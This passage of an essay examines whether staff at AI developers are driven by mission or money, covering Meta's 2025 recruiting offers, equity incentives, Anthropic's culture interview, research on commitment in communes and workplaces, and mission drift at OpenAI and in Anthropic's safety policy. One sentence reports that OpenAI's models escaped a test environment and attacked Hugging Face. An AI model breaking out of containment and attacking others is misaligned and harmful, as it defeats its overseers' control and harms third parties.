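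A rich idealist has a good reason to refuse a pay cut, because she can give the money away. Suppose she could earn $5 million more at a less admirable company. On idealistic grounds, she should turn it down only if her work at the more admirable company does more good than a $5 million donation would. Besley and Ghatak note that people may value being personally involved in a cause, so donating is an imperfect substitute. Still, someone who takes the higher salary may be just as idealistic as someone who refuses it.

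### Meta's offers in 2025

In 2025 Meta offered unusually large sums to people at companies that emphasise their missions. Sam Altman said in June that it had offered many OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly pay above that, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman said his staff thought OpenAI had a better chance of building superintelligence and "may eventually be the more valuable company". Only the first of these reasons could be idealistic, since the second is financial.

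The $100 million figure is disputed. Bort and Temkin (2025), in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, cite a researcher Meta recruited and a leaked company meeting to argue that nobody was getting a signing bonus of that size. But *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that, according to Meta executive Andrew Bosworth, some new hires had received offers of $100 million in total compensation. Altman also had an incentive to give a large number, since it made his staff's loyalty look more impressive.

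Some people accepted Meta's offers quickly. Ten days after the press reported Altman's remarks, *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) reported that Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and two colleagues were leaving for Meta. By the end of June, Meta had hired about 20 senior researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Ruoming Pang, who led work on Apple's foundation models, moved to Meta for a package that Fortune (2025) put at more than $200 million. Fortune put the median yearly pay of Meta's research scientists at about $400,000 before shares and bonuses.

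The most famous refusals came from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) relays a Wired report that several of its staff had turned down offers from Meta of between $200 million and more than $1 billion, spread over several years. Meta disputed parts of the story and said it had approached only a handful of people. TechRepublic suggested that the staff probably refused because of the mission. The refusals were also good publicity for the start-up. Palazzolo's *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* reports that every researcher Meta approached that summer declined, and that Murati sent her staff a flattering article about Meta's failed attempt to recruit them.

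Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, refused an offer from Meta that CTech, citing the Wall Street Journal, put at up to $1.5 billion over six years. He later joined Meta anyway, in October 2025. Meta had called the reported sum "ridiculous," and Thinking Machines attributed his departure to personal reasons, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*.

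Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that several more key employees left in January 2026 to return to OpenAI. Some of them may never have had an offer from Meta. But if employees refused Meta's offers in the summer because they were deeply attached to the start-up's mission, it is odd that so many of its leading people left within a year. They may instead have been attached to Murati, the chance to build a company or the prospect of a higher valuation, any of which could have changed by the winter.

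In response to Meta's offers, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, promised in a leaked memo to "recalibrate" pay, according to TBPN Digest. *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff* (Nolan, 2025) describes other companies using large retention bonuses and noncompete agreements, which temporarily stop people from working for a rival.

In Besley and Ghatak's model, a large offer from a rival improves every employee's outside option, *u*, so the employer must pay more even if their motivation, θ, has not changed. Higher pay at OpenAI is therefore not evidence that its staff had stopped believing in the mission. Besley and Ghatak find a parallel in American nonprofit hospitals, which generally tied managers' pay only weakly to financial results. The link grew stronger as managed-care insurers spread and competition increased. The managers may have had better alternatives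 while caring about patients as much as before.

### Who stays and who moves

News reports on movement between AI developers mostly name individuals and don't calculate turnover rates. Axios wrote in the summer of 2026 that Lilian Weng had become the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Google had lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, while several of Meta's expensive recruits had already left, some for OpenAI. Very high pay evidently didn't keep everyone at Meta, but we can't say whether Meta had an unusual problem without knowing how many people stayed and what the others received when they left.

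Axios also reported that more than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI. Counts of movement between two companies are rare, but this one comes without a time period or a figure for people who went from OpenAI to Apple. Apple doesn't build frontier models on OpenAI's scale, so the move could appeal to an idealist, a careerist or someone who wanted more interesting work.

Dario Amodei was reportedly worried about recruits who came for the money, but The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* reports that Anthropic paid more than any other AI developer. If so, a person who chose Anthropic over OpenAI in 2026 may have given up no pay, and we could learn nothing from the choice about how much they valued the mission. The choices of early staff are better evidence, because they joined when the rewards were less certain.

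### Devotion or a bet on the shares?

Even when someone refuses a higher offer, they may not be giving up any pay. Suppose an engineer at a private AI developer is due to receive shares over the next four years that are worth $10 million at today's price. A large public company offers her the same salary plus $25 million over the same period. If she declines, a newspaper could accurately report that she turned down an extra $15 million.

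She may have turned it down because she expects to make more by staying. Say she thinks there is a 40% chance that her employer's shares will rise eightfold, a 40% chance that they will keep their present value and a 20% chance that they will become worthless. The expected value of her shares, in millions of dollars, is then

(0.4 × 80) + (0.4 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 36

She expects refusing the $25 million offer to leave her $11 million richer. A colleague with the same shares and the same offer expects the share price not to change. If he also refuses, he gives up $15 million, so he must have some other reason to stay that is worth at least that much to him.

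The general rule is that an employee who cares only about averages, and not about risk, will refuse if

*gV* + *m* > *R*

Here *V* is the current value of the shares the employee would lose by leaving, *g* is the factor by which the employee expects that value to multiply, *R* is the rival's offer, and *m* is what staying is worth for reasons other than money. The colleague's *g* is 1, so his refusal means that his *m* is above $15 million. The engineer's *g* is 3.6, so her *m* could be anything above minus $11 million, and she might dislike the company's mission and still stay.

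Real employees care about risk. The engineer has a 60% chance of ending up with $10 million or less, and a cautious person might well take the certain $25 million. So someone may refuse it because they enjoy gambling or are already rich enough to afford a loss. Besides belief in a mission, *m* includes liking one's colleagues and disliking Meta.

The bet has paid off for some. Fore estimates that hundreds of early Anthropic employees hold shares worth at least $100 million, the size of the offers that made headlines in 2025. The people at Thinking Machines who refused Meta worked for a start-up that investors valued at $12 billion. A founder with, say, 5% of such a company would have had $600 million on paper, three times as much as a $200 million offer from Meta.

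Belief in the mission can raise *g*. An employee convinced that her company will build AGI, and build it well, will probably also expect its shares to become very valuable. Asking her whether the mission or the money mattered more in her decision to stay may not help, because she may never have had to choose between them.

To separate the two, researchers would need the full terms of the offers that employees accepted and rejected, as Stern had for his biologists, and the number of shares each person would lose by leaving. They would also need each employee's forecast of the share price, recorded before the decision, because people who stayed may later adjust their memories to fit what happened.

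Vesting dates would also help show whether employees refuse rival offers because of the mission or because they expect their shares to gain value. Employees generally keep vested shares after leaving, so an expected rise in the price of those shares is no reason to stay. If expected gains explain most refusals, people with large unvested holdings should refuse far more often than similar colleagues whose shares have mostly vested. If the mission explains most refusals, the two groups should refuse at similar rates.

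A survey could also ask employees how much more pay they would want before moving to a rival that promised to pay them whatever their unvested shares turned out to be worth. The answers would be hypothetical, and people might exaggerate their loyalty. But the share price would not affect the decision, and a follow-up question about an otherwise identical company with no stated mission could begin to separate how much employees value the mission from how much they value their colleagues and work.

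## How do companies select and train people to believe in the mission?

Employers who want to hire idealists, like economists who study them, cannot observe how much an applicant cares about the mission. A company can try to select believers before hiring, or it can hire capable people and persuade them afterwards. Anthropic does both, and more is publicly known about its methods than about those of other frontier developers.

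### Anthropic's culture interview

Every candidate at Anthropic goes through a culture interview with an employee chosen for the task. Axios' *Scoop* describes the interview based on accounts from applicants and former staff. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder question about safety measures that might reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggestions rather than a fixed script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary and how they handled it. Anthropic does not let candidates negotiate their pay.

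Two former employees told Axios that the share-price question was not always part of the process, though posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that interviewers were using it in 2025. The interview itself is older than the question. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which excerpts a Washington Post feature, reports that Anthropic used it in its early years to screen even back-office and policy recruits.

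A candidate can pass every technical round at Anthropic and still fail because of a low score in the culture interview, which assesses values, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026). Interviewers repeatedly ask why candidates made particular choices, and they give higher scores to those who can challenge the company with good reasons. Candidates who can discuss only the everyday risks of a product, and not the largest risks of AI, tend to do badly. An engineer who went through the process told The Information that recruiters also ask many candidates' friends and former colleagues about the candidates' character.

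Much less is public about how OpenAI and Google DeepMind screen applicants for belief in the mission, but OpenAI has rewarded belief after hiring. *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* (Hao, 2020) describes a pay scale that depended partly on how well employees had absorbed the company's charter, a short statement of its principles. At one level they had to understand and internalise the charter, and at a higher one they had to hold their colleagues to it. OpenAI was a small research lab then and may have changed the system since.

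Google has begun to let candidates use its Gemini model in technical interviews to see how well they work with AI, while Anthropic forbids AI in all five of its rounds. Google's change concerns skill, so it doesn't show whether Google DeepMind tests its applicants' beliefs.

### What a rehearsed answer is worth

Candidates can find out what Anthropic's interviewers want to hear. Bloomberg reported that applicants spend an average of $4,600 on private coaching. Exponent, a coaching firm, published a guide telling them to expect questions about safety, past mistakes and moral conflicts at work, with several minutes of follow-up on a single answer.

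Coaching can make the interview almost useless as a test of belief. Suppose that 60% of applicants are committed to the mission and that 95% of them answer well. If only 20% of the uncommitted applicants answer well, 88% of those who pass are committed. If coaching raises that 20% to 80%, the share falls to 64%, only slightly above the 60% the company would get by choosing at random.

The interview may also penalise honesty. One Blind user wrote that they told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, because they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer." If such answers count against candidates, the interview favours people who hide their reluctance. The answer is also poor evidence of weak commitment, since someone can hate losing a fortune and still support the decision that caused the loss.

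Interviews can still be useful, because answers to long follow-up questions are harder to fake than a prepared speech. A candidate who invents a moral quandary has to keep inventing consistent details about who objected, what they gave up and what they would now do differently. Reference checks also help, because a candidate's tutor can't coach a former colleague who remembers the candidate cutting corners.

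Anthropologists who study religion have a theory of when to trust a display of commitment. Sosis (2003), in *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, develops William Irons's idea that religious rituals work as "hard-to-fake" signs of commitment to a group. A display separates believers from pretenders if

*c*₁ ≤ *B* < *c*₂

where *B* is what a person gains by getting in, *c*₁ is what the display costs a believer, and *c*₂ is what it costs a pretender. A rehearsed answer fails this test. It costs a pretender about $4,600, while Aline Lerner, who founded another coaching company, told Bloomberg that preparation could add $200,000 to someone's salary. The benefit is more than 40 times the cost.

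An applicant's past conduct can help a company tell idealists from careerists. Suppose an engineer spent three years at a small safety nonprofit for $300,000 a year less than she could have earned elsewhere. A careerist who did the same would have given up $900,000, unless the job helped his career. The sacrifice was smaller for the engineer because she wanted to do the work.

Giving away shares might also be a convincing sign of idealism. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic offers to match employees' donations of equity one for one, up to a quarter of their grant. If an employee with a $4 million grant donates $1 million, charity receives $2 million. The match benefits someone who had always planned to donate, but someone who only wants to look generous still loses $1 million, less any tax relief. Employees decide whether to donate after Anthropic has hired them,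 so the decision can't help with selection. And if managers started to favour donors, careerists would have a reason to donate.

Accepting lower pay would be an obvious sign of commitment, but Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI developer. The Next Web quotes one software developer's view that nobody can really test conviction while pay is this high. However, demanding a financial sacrifice would turn away believers with debts or children to support.

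Amodei credits the loyalty of Anthropic's staff to its practice of rejecting very talented people who lack other qualities, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Anthropic News* (2026). Two employees who left came back within two weeks and apologised. 虎嗅网 reports that 80% of Anthropic's employees stay at least two years, the highest rate among comparable AI companies. But the rising value of unvested shares may explain much of this retention.

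### How organisations build commitment

An organisation can still change what people believe after they join. In *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations* (1961), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni drew on existing studies of prisons, factories, churches and many other organisations to distinguish three ways of getting people to do what an organisation wants: force, pay and appeals to shared values. Each tends to produce a different attitude. Prisoners resent the prison, factory workers calculate what the job is worth to them, and churchgoers feel a moral commitment. Etzioni also observed that selection and training can partly replace each other, so an organisation that admits only believers needs to do less to instil belief through training.

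Etzioni thought that two of these methods tend to weaken each other when an organisation relies heavily on both for the same people. If that is right, very high pay could undermine a developer's appeals to its mission by teaching employees to judge their work by what they gain from it. In the data-entry experiment by Hedblom and colleagues, however, pay and a social message reinforced each other. But the workers in that experiment stayed only ten days, and Etzioni was writing about attitudes that form over years.

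In *Commitment and Social Organization*, Kanter (1968) examined how communes keep their members. She used historical records to compare the practices of 30 American utopian communities, nine of which had lasted at least 25 years. Those nine had asked more of their members than the others had. Kanter described six processes that build commitment. The right-hand column of the table gives the nearest equivalent at an AI developer, an analogy that is not part of her study.

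| Process | In a commune | At an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sacrifice | Giving up alcohol or sex | Very little, since the pay is so high |
| Investment | Handing over one's property | Unvested shares, which employees lose if they leave |
| Renunciation | Limiting contact with outsiders | Secrecy about work, though staff keep their outside friends |
| Communion | Shared work, songs and ceremonies | Company-wide talks and nicknames for staff |
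| Mortification | Confession and criticism by the group | Interview questions about one's own moral failings |
| Transcendence | Awe of a leader or a doctrine | A sense that the chief executive can foresee the future |

Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019), in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*, relay several criticisms of Kanter's study, including that she counted practices without measuring how strong each one was. They surveyed existing communities, analysed answers from 215, and found that how a community made decisions mattered more to its success than any other factor. But they measured success with 13 ratings of the decision-making process, so the result partly followed from their choice of measure.

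Research on communes gives AI companies little reason to expect much from ritual. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Sosis and Bressler collected the rules of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Rubin and colleagues report the study's finding that the practices that did most to keep communes going were hard to fake, such as wearing a uniform or surrendering possessions. But according to a passage from The Economist quoted on Overcoming Bias, only religious communes lasted longer the more they demanded of their members, while secular ones did not.

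Religion may also matter less to a commune's survival than it once did. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) followed 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after controlling for size, age and land ownership.

### Control through culture and colleagues

Gideon Kunda studied a workplace much closer to an AI developer. For *Engineering Culture* (1992), he spent about a year in the engineering division of a large American technology company he called "Tech", sitting in on meetings, interviewing people and collecting internal documents. Managers rarely told engineers exactly what to do. They used speeches, workshops, slogans and written descriptions of the company's culture to encourage engineers to see themselves as self-driven people who would do what was right for Tech. Many engineers worked very long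 hours because they felt they ought to, and some burned out.

Kunda called this normative control, meaning that a company steers employees through shared beliefs and feelings instead of rules or pay. It could work even though the engineers made fun of the slogans and many took pride in keeping some distance from them. The company tolerated the jokes, and engineers who had joked could feel independent and go back to working just as hard. Clerical and temporary workers were exposed to much less of the culture and received more ordinary supervision, which suggests that an AI developer's sales contractors may also experience its mission differently from its researchers.

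In Kunda's study, the culture came mostly from managers. James Barker showed in *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993) that colleagues can enforce a culture more strictly than managers do. He observed and interviewed workers at ISE, a pseudonym for a small American circuit board manufacturer, after it replaced supervisors with self-managing teams. The teams first agreed on values from the company head's vision statement, then turned them into expectations, such as staying late to get an order out on time. As new workers arrived, the teams made firm rules, such as on punctuality, and confronted members who broke them.

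One worker told Barker that he used to be able to chat when the boss was away, but now his whole team could see what he was doing. The rules were also harder to resent than a supervisor's orders, because the workers had made them. Anthropic's culture interview is partly similar, because colleagues help decide who is committed enough to join. An ordinary employee from any department can conduct the interview and veto the candidate.

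### Livermore's weapons scientists

The nuclear weapons scientists Hugh Gusterson studied come closest to the moral situation of people who fear AI and build it. Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, moved in the late 1980s to Livermore, California, home of a laboratory that designed them. Secrecy kept him out of most of the laboratory, so he interviewed scientists, socialized with them and went to their churches. He published the results as *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

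The scientists thought about ethics and were not warmongers. Some were liberals, including people who had opposed the Vietnam War, and many had come for interesting problems, good equipment and an alternative to university life. Gusterson found that they learned a shared way to answer moral doubts. They reasoned that nuclear weapons exist to deter war, so making them reliable helps ensure that nobody uses them. A scientist could then see designing a bomb as responsible and refusing as naive.

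Daily life at the laboratory made this reasoning feel natural. New scientists waited for a security clearance while investigators looked into their private lives, and once cleared, they shared secrets they could not discuss at home. The most important step was taking part in a nuclear test. A successful test raised a designer's standing, but Gusterson argues that seeing a bomb behave as predicted also gave scientists a feeling of mastery, which made it easier to believe that humans could control nuclear weapons.

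AI developers' staff can make a similar argument, that careful people should build a dangerous technology because others will build it anyway. Testing new models may reassure them in a similar way. A researcher who spends months finding and fixing a model's faults may become more confident that the company can control the next one, whether or not the tests justify it. One important difference is that Livermore's scientists could tell themselves that nobody would ever use their weapons in war, whereas more than a billion people already use AI.

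We can't determine from Gusterson's research how many minds the laboratory changed, because people with the strongest objections presumably never applied and others may have left before he arrived. The same problem affects any attempt to explain why staff at an AI developer agree with one another. To separate selection from persuasion, a researcher would have to record recruits' views before they joined and ask them again several years later.

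### Talks, essays and shared houses

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he spends a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on Anthropic's culture. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the company has become too big for him to weigh in on every technical decision. Twice a month he talks to the staff for an hour, with a three- or four-page document, about products, geopolitics and the AI industry. Employees call these talks "Dario Vision Quests". He also writes long messages and answers questions on Slack.

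The talks and memos have produced beliefs that employees treat as obvious, including that AI more capable than people is inevitable and that the United States must limit China's development of AI, according to the Washington Post's reporting on Slashdot. Staff call themselves "Ants". They jokingly call their wariness of Sam Altman "Sama Derangement Syndrome", according to 凤凰网's *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026). One employee said that Amodei could see the future, and another said that he had in his head the singularity, a point at which AI progress becomes explosive.

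Amodei also asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down why they chose it. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports that he wants to shame rivals into copying Anthropic's safer practices. The request may also affect how new hires remember their own motives. After telling OpenAI that they chose Anthropic because of safety, they may find it harder to remember that the shares mattered too.

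OpenAI has also had rituals. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023) describes how Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party. At a retreat for the company's leaders, he burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI with the wrong goals. Both episodes involve one senior scientist and don't show what most of the staff believed. Comparable details about Google DeepMind are scarce.

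Some shared beliefs predate the companies. In early 2016 Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela lived in a group house with her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charitable funder influenced by effective altruism. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, they argued there with Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about the right way to build AI. Brockman had already tried to recruit Dario and another housemate. When colleagues are also friends, housemates or spouses, an employee who loses faith in the company's approach may risk those relationships as well as a job. But friends outside the company can give an employee the confidence to disagree with it, provided those friends don't all share its views.

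### The charge that it is a cult

People in the industry, as well as outside critics, make the comparison with a cult. One Anthropic hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", according to a screenshot that the Washington Post saw. Some AI researchers described the company's staff to The Information as "cultish". Anthropic's investors say privately that Amodei is more like a religious leader than a chief executive, 凤凰网 reports. Bucar (2026) argues more broadly in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* that technology leaders' "eschatology", a religious term for beliefs about how the future will unfold, shapes how they develop AI.

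The charge is serious where it concerns beliefs that employees can't easily test. A former employee told the Washington Post that people at Anthropic see themselves as the responsible ones and conclude that "it's responsible to acquire more power." Staff who accept this reasoning can treat almost any growth in the company's power as good for humanity, so growth will rarely give them a reason to doubt the mission.

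Anthropic's defenders reply that open argument is part of the culture. Interviewers reward candidates who push back, and Bloomberg's reporter said the company wants people who think differently. Anthropic asks staff to disagree kindly and directly, and to assume good intentions. Amodei says he tries to acknowledge problems and avoid "corpo speak", the defensive language that companies use in public. He also says everyone at Anthropic trusts that their colleagues are there for the right reasons. If so, employees may find it easier to criticise a plan, because nobody will suspect them of wanting the company to fail.

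The word "cult" is an exaggeration. Employees can read criticism of the company, go home to people who don't work there, and leave for a well-paid job at a rival. They give up far less than members of the communes Kanter studied did. The hiring manager's text also reads like a joke, and members of a closed sect don't usually joke about the sect with people it has rejected.

Still, an organisation can allow plenty of argument while tightly controlling what its members believe. The engineers Kunda studied mocked their company's culture but remained under its influence. Anthropic's employees might argue fiercely over when to release a model, yet hardly ever discuss whether the company should build it. A leader may also hear objections without acting on them. The Information describes a meeting in which a director proposed a campaign to improve AI's public image and Amodei rejected the idea because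 the stakes were "more existential". It also reports that he has largely ignored advice from outside a small inner circle. That may have been good judgement, but it shows that a leader can be candid with others without letting them influence decisions.

The culture interview makes the reply harder to assess. If it works as intended, people who think nobody should build this technology will seldom get a job at Anthropic. Its staff could then argue freely and still agree on whether anyone should build it, the question that most divides them from their critics.

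## Does attachment to the mission survive commercial pressure?

A company's actual priorities can move away from its stated purpose even if it hired people who believe in that purpose. Researchers call this mission drift. The standard example comes from microfinance, the practice of making very small loans to poor people. A lender that starts with $200 loans to market traders may find that a $5,000 loan to a shopkeeper takes about as much work and earns far more. If it makes a few more of the larger loans every year, it can become an ordinary bank without anyone deciding to stop serving the poor.

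Mission drift is hard to prove because most organisations have several aims and a broad mission statement gives outsiders little to measure. A company's promises and behaviour can also change independently.

Employees who notice their company drifting from its mission may resist from inside, leave, or reinterpret the mission so that commercial success seems to serve it. New hires may also lower the share of employees who believe in the mission, even if nobody changes their mind.

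### Other businesses with a social purpose

Employees sometimes resist commercial pressure successfully. *Difficult Decoupling* (Turco, 2012) is a study, based on first-hand observation, of Motherhood, Inc., a company that offered support and services to new mothers. Earlier research had found that attempts to sell things in personal areas of life can fail because the public finds them distasteful. At Motherhood, Inc., the public accepted the commercial project, but the employees resisted and it failed.

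Turco's explanation concerns decoupling, or keeping an organisation's public face separate from how it runs. A business that sells to anxious new mothers needs to look caring and hide its sales targets. Customers may see only the caring side, but employees see both. Warm public language probably also attracts staff who take it seriously, and they will mind more than others when a manager tells them to sell.

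Staff at AI developers also hear company talks about benefiting humanity and can watch the revenue figures. But Turco studied a single company, and engineers who train models rarely meet users in person. They may find a commercial motive easier to ignore when they see customers only as numbers on a dashboard.

*Organizational Culture as Material for Resistance*, a 2026 conference paper based on interviews with employees and labour activists in technology and media, describes something similar in better-paid jobs. Many of the workers believed strongly in their work and their industry but doubted their managers' ethics. They used the industry's norms to justify protest as part of the job. Kunda's engineers worked harder because they had absorbed their company's culture, but that kind of culture can evidently also give people grounds to object.

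Other organisations seem to avoid the conflict, at least for a while. *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (Pinz, 2024) is a case study of how 14 nonprofit microfinance lenders create value for their borrowers and cover their costs. The successful lenders explicitly ranked their goals, stating which were ends and which were only means. They then built a shared culture around that ranking, so that staff knew what the money was for.

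Whether a lender ranks its mission or money first can affect how it uses extra funds. Suppose one lender aims to reach as many poor borrowers as it can while covering its costs, and another aims to earn as much as it can while making at least half its loans to the poor. In an average year, they might lend to mostly the same people. But if each unexpectedly receives $1 million, the first will look for more poor borrowers, while the second will put up to half of it wherever it earns most. The study's lenders were nonprofits without shareholders, however, so ranking money second was easier for them than it would be for OpenAI.

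A business can also redefine itself so that selling is part of the cause. The Rotterdam School of Management describes research that followed Fairphone, an Amsterdam company that makes phones with more ethically sourced materials, from its beginnings to early 2015. The researchers found an acute risk of mission drift when the company came under pressure to show growth. Fairphone dealt with this by coming to see itself as a "campaigning enterprise", in which each phone sold helped the company argue for fairer supply chains.

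Reinterpretation of this kind can be sincere and correct, or an excuse. One test is whether the new version of the mission still rules out anything profitable. Fairphone presumably could not switch to the cheapest minerals and still call itself a campaign. If a company's staff can't name any profitable step that their mission rules out, the mission no longer constrains the business.

### OpenAI, from laboratory to public benefit corporation

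OpenAI first changed its structure in March 2019, when it created a for-profit arm that capped early investors' returns at 100 times their money. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that a nonprofit could not raise that much. According to Hao's 2020 account, the change unsettled employees, and managers gave them a list of questions and answers, including one about whether they could trust OpenAI.

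At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Amodei later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust. Those who left were among the employees most worried about advanced AI, so their departure probably lowered the average level of worry among OpenAI's staff.

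The next large loss followed the crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and nearly all the staff signed a letter demanding his return. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned within days of each other. OpenAI had set up the team the year before to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Leike complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, but Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial.

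OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into the rest of its research. Altman acknowledged publicly that the company had a lot more to do on safety and said it was committed to doing it.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained by August. He said that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He also described a chilling effect on publishing research about the risks of AGI. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about risks crucial.

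These departures look like a response to drift only if long-term safety was a large part of the mission. Goldman also cites prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who thought AGI was decades away and its dangers overhyped. An employee who agreed with them could have seen the move towards products as a sensible correction. Still, OpenAI itself had told the public that controlling such systems was an urgent problem.

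Two more departures that year show that employees cared about different parts of the mission. Suchir Balaji left in August after nearly four years, having concluded that the company's use of copyrighted material broke the law. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, left in October, partly because he wanted to publish more freely. OpenAI reassigned his team's members. Fortune noted an earlier dispute over research, in which Altman criticised the board member Helen Toner for co-writing a paper that was implicitly critical of OpenAI.

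OpenAI then tried to finish the restructuring it had begun in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control, because investors wanted ordinary shares. Twelve former employees asked a federal court to consider their objections. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed the new structure that October. The former employees probably deserve little credit for the result, since the attorneys general, unlike them, had legal power over the plan.

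Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured. The deletion is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because OpenAI's 2018 charter, published before it had a for-profit arm, already left that word out and gave the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams is better evidence of its priorities.

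OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she had spent two years helping to guide safety policy and shape how OpenAI built and priced its models. She objected that a business built on what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs could manipulate those people. She did not oppose advertising in general, writing in a New York Times essay quoted by Futurism, "I don't believe ads are immoral or unethical."

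A researcher who quit OpenAI over ads in ChatGPT compared the company with Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and then weakened the promise as advertising income grew. Madhyamam's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of Facebook-style drift* also reports that she had joined in the hope of helping AI's developers to foresee the harm it might do and prevent it. By the time she left, she thought OpenAI had lost interest in that work.

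OpenAI's defence is a clear case of reinterpretation. It said that advertising would support the mission by paying for wider access to ChatGPT, that advertisements would not influence the answers, and that it would not sell users' conversations to advertisers. The argument has some force, since a student who can't afford a subscription benefits from a free product. But nearly any source of income could pay for access, so the argument offers little help in deciding which ones to refuse. Hitzig was concerned about what OpenAI would do once it depended on the advertising money, and its promises at the launch could not resolve that concern.

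In the same week, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other work. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission. The company had created it in September 2024, on the day its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, announced she was leaving. The company called the closure a routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left by the summer. The team was a tiny part of the workforce and, given its job, its importance may have been more symbolic than practical.

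The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded a larger safety team, Preparedness, in July 2026, weeks after the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle biological and cyber risks. This may work better, since it puts risk specialists next to the engineers who build the models. In August, OpenAI slowed the development of a new model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company calls a critical threshold, a costly step for a firm preparing to go public.

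David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". OpenAI has long argued that releasing products step by step, which it calls iterative deployment, is a way to make AI safe because the company learns from each release. Robinson came to see this as trial and error that guarantees periodic failures, and he thought the failures were growing as the models improved, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

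Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and described himself as one of its longest-serving employees. The company's growth supports this. It had about 770 employees in November 2023 and roughly 4,500 by July 2026, so even if all 770 had stayed, they would have made up only 17% of the staff. Most people at OpenAI therefore arrived after the crisis over Altman and have known it only as a fast-growing consumer business.

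### Anthropic's safety policy and its investors

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more careful company, so Anthropic is a harder test of whether belief can withstand commercial pressure. The best record of any drift is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. The table summarises the policy's versions, using Anthropic's change log and Williams and Freund's analysis in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

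| Version | Date | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | A commitment to pause development and release if Anthropic cannot put the required safeguards in place |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A broader exception if a rival is about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards; tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New danger levels for weapons development and for automated AI research |
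| 2.2 | May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer among the thieves that security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No commitment to pause; Anthropic's own plans separated from its advice to the industry; regular public reports on risk |
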